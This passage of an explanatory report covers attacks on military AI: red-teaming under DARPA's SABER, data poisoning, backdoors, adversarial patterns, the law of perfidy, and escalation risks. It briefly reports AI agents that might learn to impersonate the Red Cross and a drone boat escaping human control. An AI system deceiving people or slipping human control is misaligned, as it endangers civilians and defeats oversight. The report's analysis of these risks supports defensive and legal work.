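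*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The aim is to raise *R* by 40 percent over the four experiments in each exercise.

The red team could reach that target without doing more damage. With equal weights, and *P* at 0.8 and *T* and *C* at 0.6, *R* is 1.5. If the team halves the time and cost, *R* rises to 2.14, an increase of 43 percent, although the vehicle still drives at 80 percent of normal speed. Cheap, quick attacks are dangerous in war, so the formula makes sense, but anyone reading the results will also need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

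DARPA announced SABER in March 2025, and contractors started work in 2026. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). HigherGov, a site that republishes contract notices, lists the contract as running from February 2026 to January 2028. BidPulsar, a similar site, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May for physical attacks and field tests. If SABER has kept to its plan since February, the ground-vehicle exercise is now under way and the drone exercise will begin around March 2027. DARPA has not published any results.

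SABER was meant to cover systems that could enter service within one to three years of its launch, so some may be in use before the red team finishes. It also excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing language models. But companies test them mostly as commercial products, and Maven's users now query battlefield data through a language model.

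### Requirements and the means to meet them

American rules already include much of this. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The directive deals with weapons, so it is less clear how far it covers decision-support software such as Maven. In December 2025, Congress also told the Pentagon to write a department-wide AI security policy, along with security standards for its AI contractors that cover threats such as data poisoning.

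According to Bastian's 2025 presentation, no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, the department had no test ground where the teams could combine physical and digital attacks, and the available tools were inadequate. SABER is supposed to fill some of these gaps, but its three known contracts total less than $13 million.

Daniels found in August 2026 that the technology was still advancing faster than the rules on authority, the testing and the training that troops need. The report recommends testing AI under battlefield conditions absent from its training data, and getting users' complaints to manufacturers faster. The report's criticism of the testing has some credibility because its funders include companies that sell AI to the military and might be expected to favour faster adoption.

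The Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget for independent testers by two-thirds while developing far more for them to test. In its *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), the Department of War requests $112 million for operational test and evaluation, down from $336 million in 2026, while total spending on research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. The cut would not necessarily mean fewer tests of AI, because the armed services pay for much of their own testing and the smaller budget line covers all kinds of weapons. Congress could also restore the money.

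## Could attacks on military AI endanger civilians or widen a war?

A missile diverted from its target by deception can hit civilians instead. In the Second World War, the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study in the International Review of the Red Cross, Kwik (2024) presumes that the British wanted to protect military targets and did not want English homes destroyed.

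Deceiving a drone could have a similar result. The plastic sheeting in Zaporizhzhia may stop a Russian drone from recognising a propane tank, but the drone may then attack another target on its list. The danger depends on what is nearby, since a drone that overlooks a striped truck on an empty road will probably crash in a field.

An opponent could also deliberately trick AI weapons into firing on civilians. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with around 90 percent certainty, even when they turned it round. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik imagines an army secretly handing out such turtles at a market in an occupied town. The occupier's automatic sentry guns shoot the people carrying the turtles, and public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw the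 guns. The army would have to know the guns' AI model well, or design the turtles using a substitute model and be lucky enough that they also fool the guns. But the turtles wouldn't have to work reliably, because a few deaths might be enough to get the guns withdrawn.

False data can also mislead people who have nothing to do with the war. Fake warships in ship-tracking broadcasts, meant to fool an enemy's targeting software, could send a tanker off course. The effects of physical attacks on AI would spread further. Homeland Security Newswire expects adversaries to attack networks, data centres and undersea cables, many of which also serve civilians. Price (2020), in the Harvard National Security Journal, cites an estimate that about 98 percent of US government communications travel over networks that civilians own and run.

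### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows most deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. Soldiers who raise a white flag, wait for the enemy to approach and then open fire break this rule. Raising the flag only to gain time doesn't break it, but is still illegal because a separate rule bans all misuse of the flag of truce and of emblems such as the red cross.

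Painting stripes on a truck is therefore a lawful ruse. The law is less clear if soldiers wear a uniform patch that causes an automatic gun to classify them as Red Cross staff, then walk past the gun and kill its owners, because no person believes they are Red Cross staff.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, describes a similar case on which its experts disagreed. In it, an enemy sends malicious software to an officer's pacemaker, which accepts the software as a genuine update and later kills the officer. Most of the experts considered this perfidy. The others did not, because "confidence presupposes human involvement".

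Price agrees with the minority, mainly because of the wording. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and computers process information without believing it. American law and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also argues that a wider rule would unduly restrict cyber operations, which usually have to hide among civilian code, and that other rules already protect hospitals and civilians. Kwik prefers the minority's reading too.

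The best argument for the majority's reading is the rule's purpose. As Price explains, the rule assures soldiers that an enemy may not lawfully use their respect for protected people to harm them. If soldiers repeatedly get past automatic guns by passing as medics, the guns' owners will have good reason to make the guns ignore the "medic" label, and real medics will lose their protection even though no person was ever deceived. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, gives a similar reason for protecting certain symbols, which is that nobody could trust anyone if deception had no limits. The rule's wording favours Price's reading, but the majority's would protect medics better.

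The case for perfidy is stronger if an officer reads the false label and calls off a strike, because a person has then been misled. But the soldiers wearing the patch may know only that guns don't fire at people who wear it, not what the label was, which makes it hard to prove that they meant to abuse the red cross. Kwik also considers a case in which an opponent makes software falsely report dozens of civilians around an arms depot. This resembles the crime of using human shields, but Kwik's first instinct is that it isn't one, because no civilians are in danger.

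An army could break these rules without anyone deciding to. Kwik and Wiese warn that AI agents defending a network might learn to imitate the Red Cross because doing so makes attackers stop, according to the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025).

### Who is responsible for the harm?

The law of war defines an "attack" as an act of violence and requires whoever carries one out to aim only at military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If an enemy uses a pattern on a turtle to trick a sentry gun into shooting villagers, the gun's owner can say that the enemy caused the shooting, and the enemy can say that it never controlled the gun. Kwik worries that neither side will then take the required precautions.

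Kwik proposes that the author of a countermeasure should have an attacker's duties if violent harm was foreseeable. The answer then depends on what the author wanted and knew:

| Aim of the countermeasure | Is it an attack by its author? |
|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make the system fire on civilians | Yes, and an illegal one |
| Make the system waste its fire, wherever it lands | Yes, if harm is foreseeable |
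| Make the system less accurate in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
| Hide the author's own forces | Usually not, except on a broad definition of attack |

Poisoning is less likely to count, because whoever poisons a model seldom knows where or when the enemy will use it. The covert peacetime poisoning that Conti proposes would often fall outside the definition for this reason. A backdoor is more likely to count, because whoever plants it chooses when to trigger it. In every case, the system's owner must test and monitor it, and a violation by the enemy doesn't release the owner from its own duties.

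This goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide by legal experts. The manual gives an attacker's duties to a hacker who intends an enemy weapon to strike indiscriminately, but a hacker who foresees this without intending it may breach only more general duties of care. Kwik objects that even a careful owner may be unable to see an adversarial pattern before it takes effect, so leaving the main duties with the weapon's owner would leave civilians unprotected.

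No one appears to have published a direct reply to Kwik, but earlier work by the lawyer William Boothby suggests a different answer. Boothby compares some countermeasures to a fencer's parry, in which the fencer turns a blow aside without choosing where it lands. On this view, the person who parries does not become the attacker. Boothby's test depends mainly on what the person using the countermeasure wanted, while Kwik's depends on what that person knew.

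Kwik's test is hard to reconcile with the law, which lists decoys as lawful ruses, because an inflatable tank beside a block of flats can draw a missile just as an adversarial banner can. Kwik could answer that a careful officer has some chance of recognising an inflatable tank but not an imperceptible pattern. If so, the system's owner should bear more responsibility when the pattern is visible, like the garish patches and zebra stripes in earlier examples, than when it is hidden.

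A deception can make harm to civilians quite foreseeable overall, even if each missile it attracts is unlikely to cause any. Suppose an army sets up false targets in a town and expects each missile they attract to have a 5 percent chance of hitting an occupied house. If the targets attract 20 missiles, the chance of at least one such hit is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

A rule based on knowledge may also give armies a reason to stay ignorant. An army that tests its pattern carefully will learn which objects an enemy drone might hit instead, and so take on more duties than an army that paints the pattern without testing it. Kwik notes that general duties to spare civilians apply even to countermeasures that are not attacks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

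Kwik concedes that it will be hard to prove what a countermeasure's author knew, and suggests inferring it from how the countermeasure works. But usually only the system's owner has the records to do this, and the owner has a motive to blame the enemy. With decision-support software, a court would also have to ask whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the corrupted advice. A manual on international law and AI in warfare may address some of these problems. Kwik is on the drafting team for the project, which runs from 2025 to 2027, according to his Völkerrechtsblog author profile, *Jonathan Kwik*.

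### Was it an attack or a malfunction?

Lawyers can apply any of these rules only if someone can show that a deception took place. A detector that labels a bus as a tank gives the same output whether an enemy altered the bus or the light was bad. Error counts may not reveal a deception either. If a system averages 100 independent serious errors a month, the monthly count will typically vary by about 10 either way, so an enemy could cause five more without producing a noticeable rise.

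Investigators can look for a repeated pattern, such as the same mark on every vehicle the model missed. But if someone has poisoned the training data, investigators may find only wrong labels, which could also be mistakes by tired contractors.

The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how hard it is to establish a cause even when nobody suggests that the enemy used deception. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school. The strike killed 123 children, according to officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises their account: the intelligence was out of date, the pace of the air campaign left little time for checks, and some staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.

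The site had once been part of a military compound. An American analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as designed and still do less than its users expect. The available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

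AI models can also make such a mistake without enemy interference. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI, showed commercial models real satellite images of the school and asked them to mark targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of ordinary trials. Vals did not test the versions that armed forces use, so the figure is weak evidence about Maven. Still, an investigator who suspected tampering would first have to rule out errors like this.

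*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when journalists and others asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. If the records don't show whether AI was used in a strike, the Pentagon has little chance of determining whether an enemy corrupted the AI.

### RAND Europe's scenarios

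This uncertainty is central to RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published in September 2026 for the British Foreign Office. The study is about strategic stability, which a companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. RAND Europe reasoned through five scenarios, which illustrate the range of possible effects but don't measure them or show how likely each one is. It drew five findings from the scenarios.

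- **Credibility.** If enemies or allies think that Britain's AI can be fooled, they will have less faith in its defences.
- **Offence and defence.** Attacks on AI may favour the offence.
- **Attribution.** It is hard to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction and hard to identify the culprit, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust.
- **Non-state actors.** As the methods spread, armed groups could use them too, which would add to the list of suspects.
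- **Nuclear links.** Conventional and nuclear forces share some command and communications systems, so an attack meant for the first could accidentally affect the second.

The finding on offence is the weakest. European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* partly supports it, noting that a cyber attack on an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building the system. But another RAND study, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, predicts that AI will make military networks more resilient to cyber attacks in the long term. Even if AI is easier to fool than to protect, that doesn't necessarily help whoever starts a war. An invading army that finds its targets with AI is also vulnerable to decoys and paint, so the advantage may go to whichever side depends less on AI.

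Another reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues found many such attacks impractical in RAND's earlier experiments on hiding. An armed group with a 3D printer could make a turtle, but it would still have to find a pattern that fooled the model it was targeting.

An attack need not be precise to raise the risk of nuclear escalation. A satellite might supply pictures to conventional targeting software and also help warn of nuclear launches. An enemy that corrupts its data to protect a tank column may then appear to be blinding the warning system before a nuclear strike. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, also warns that military AI outside nuclear weapon systems can affect nuclear escalation, partly by leaving less time for decisions.

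### The Atlantic Council's objection

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, published in March 2026, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be greater once armies depend on it. It also argues that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, because escalation depends on effects on the ground, especially the choice of target, the damage and the casualties.

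The project drew on interviews, scenario exercises and an off-the-record workshop in Washington. Participants ranked responses to an imaginary attack by massed AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse to disable the drones over its own territory.

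The report also describes three possible futures. In the first, armies manage the risks with good cyber security and reliable power supplies. In the second, which it considers less likely but more dangerous, states come to see nuclear electromagnetic weapons as a legitimate response to AI. In the third, governments race for advantages that AI doesn't offer, and the race itself is destabilising.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. RAND Europe's findings could hold even if the vulnerabilities are not a new kind. The Atlantic Council accepts that AI's speed and opacity increase the risk of miscalculation, and that foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from a system failure. It also considers people the most vulnerable part of the system, which is consistent with past deceptions of radio operators and planners.

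The disagreement is over whether an attack on AI can destabilise relations between states before it does visible damage. RAND Europe's finding on credibility implies that it can, because an enemy that suspects a weakness may become bolder before any fighting starts. If escalation instead depends on physical effects, a corrupted model matters mainly once it causes a strike or a collision.

The Baltic exercise can't settle this, because nobody would mistake a visible mass of drones for a software fault. A more relevant exercise would show two groups of officials the same failed warning system, tell only one group that an enemy might have tampered with it, and compare their decisions.

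The near-boarding of the Chinese merchant ship fits parts of both views. Aircraft took off because of a false report that had damaged nothing, but China would have reacted mainly to the boarding. The Atlantic Council's position is more convincing for most of the battlefield, since no government is likely to widen a war because painted trucks fooled a drone. But with nuclear warning systems, leaders may have to act on a suspicion before they can see any damage, so RAND Europe's position is more convincing there.

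### Red lines

RAND Europe recommends that governments agree on clear red lines and open channels of communication with their rivals. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more specific proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems.

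These rules have a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the rules restrict only what machines may do on their own, and people would order most of the deceptions that RAND Europe worries about. An officer who approves corrupting a shared satellite's data breaks neither ban on autonomous action, and may not know that the satellite has a nuclear role. A ban on interfering with nuclear warning data by any method would cover this case better. For it to work, each side would have to tell the other which systems to leave alone, which would reveal the ones that matter most.

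Verification is also a problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily check whether a person or a program started a cyber attack.

### A hotline

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither government explained at the time what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two countries were still developing it.

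Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) connects the agreement to the Chinese ship because officials met to discuss AI two days after CNN reported the incident on 18 September. Neither government has made that connection, and the dates alone are weak evidence for it.

A US-China hotline would help most with accidents. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. If such a boat hit a Chinese vessel, a quick call might prevent retaliation. The hotline proposal included warning the other side when an autonomous system did something that could look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

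A US-China AI incident channel would be less useful against deception. A government that had corrupted its rival's software could deny it, and the victim might not want to call, since asking about a suspicious error would reveal to the enemy that the attack had worked. The channel could also exclude quiet tampering. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

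### Shared reports

RAND Europe also recommends that allies share information about attacks on AI and review each serious incident. Armies have reasons to resist, because publishing a report of a successful deception shows every enemy what works and may damage the credibility that RAND Europe wants to protect. For now, the public has to rely on collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose entries on the Chinese ship and the Minab strike draw on news reports.

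Allies could exchange classified reports instead. These would be most useful where armies buy the same software, because a disguise that fools one country's drones may fool another's. But the reports would help only if they reached the people who need them. In the Minab case, the analyst's note about the school existed for years without reaching the people who chose the targets.

The other remedies also depend on good records. A government can't credibly tell a rival over a hotline that a strike was a malfunction if it doesn't know what its software did. For each recommendation, a system should therefore store the data it used, the model version and the name of the person who approved it. This would be easier for a system such as Maven than for a small drone.
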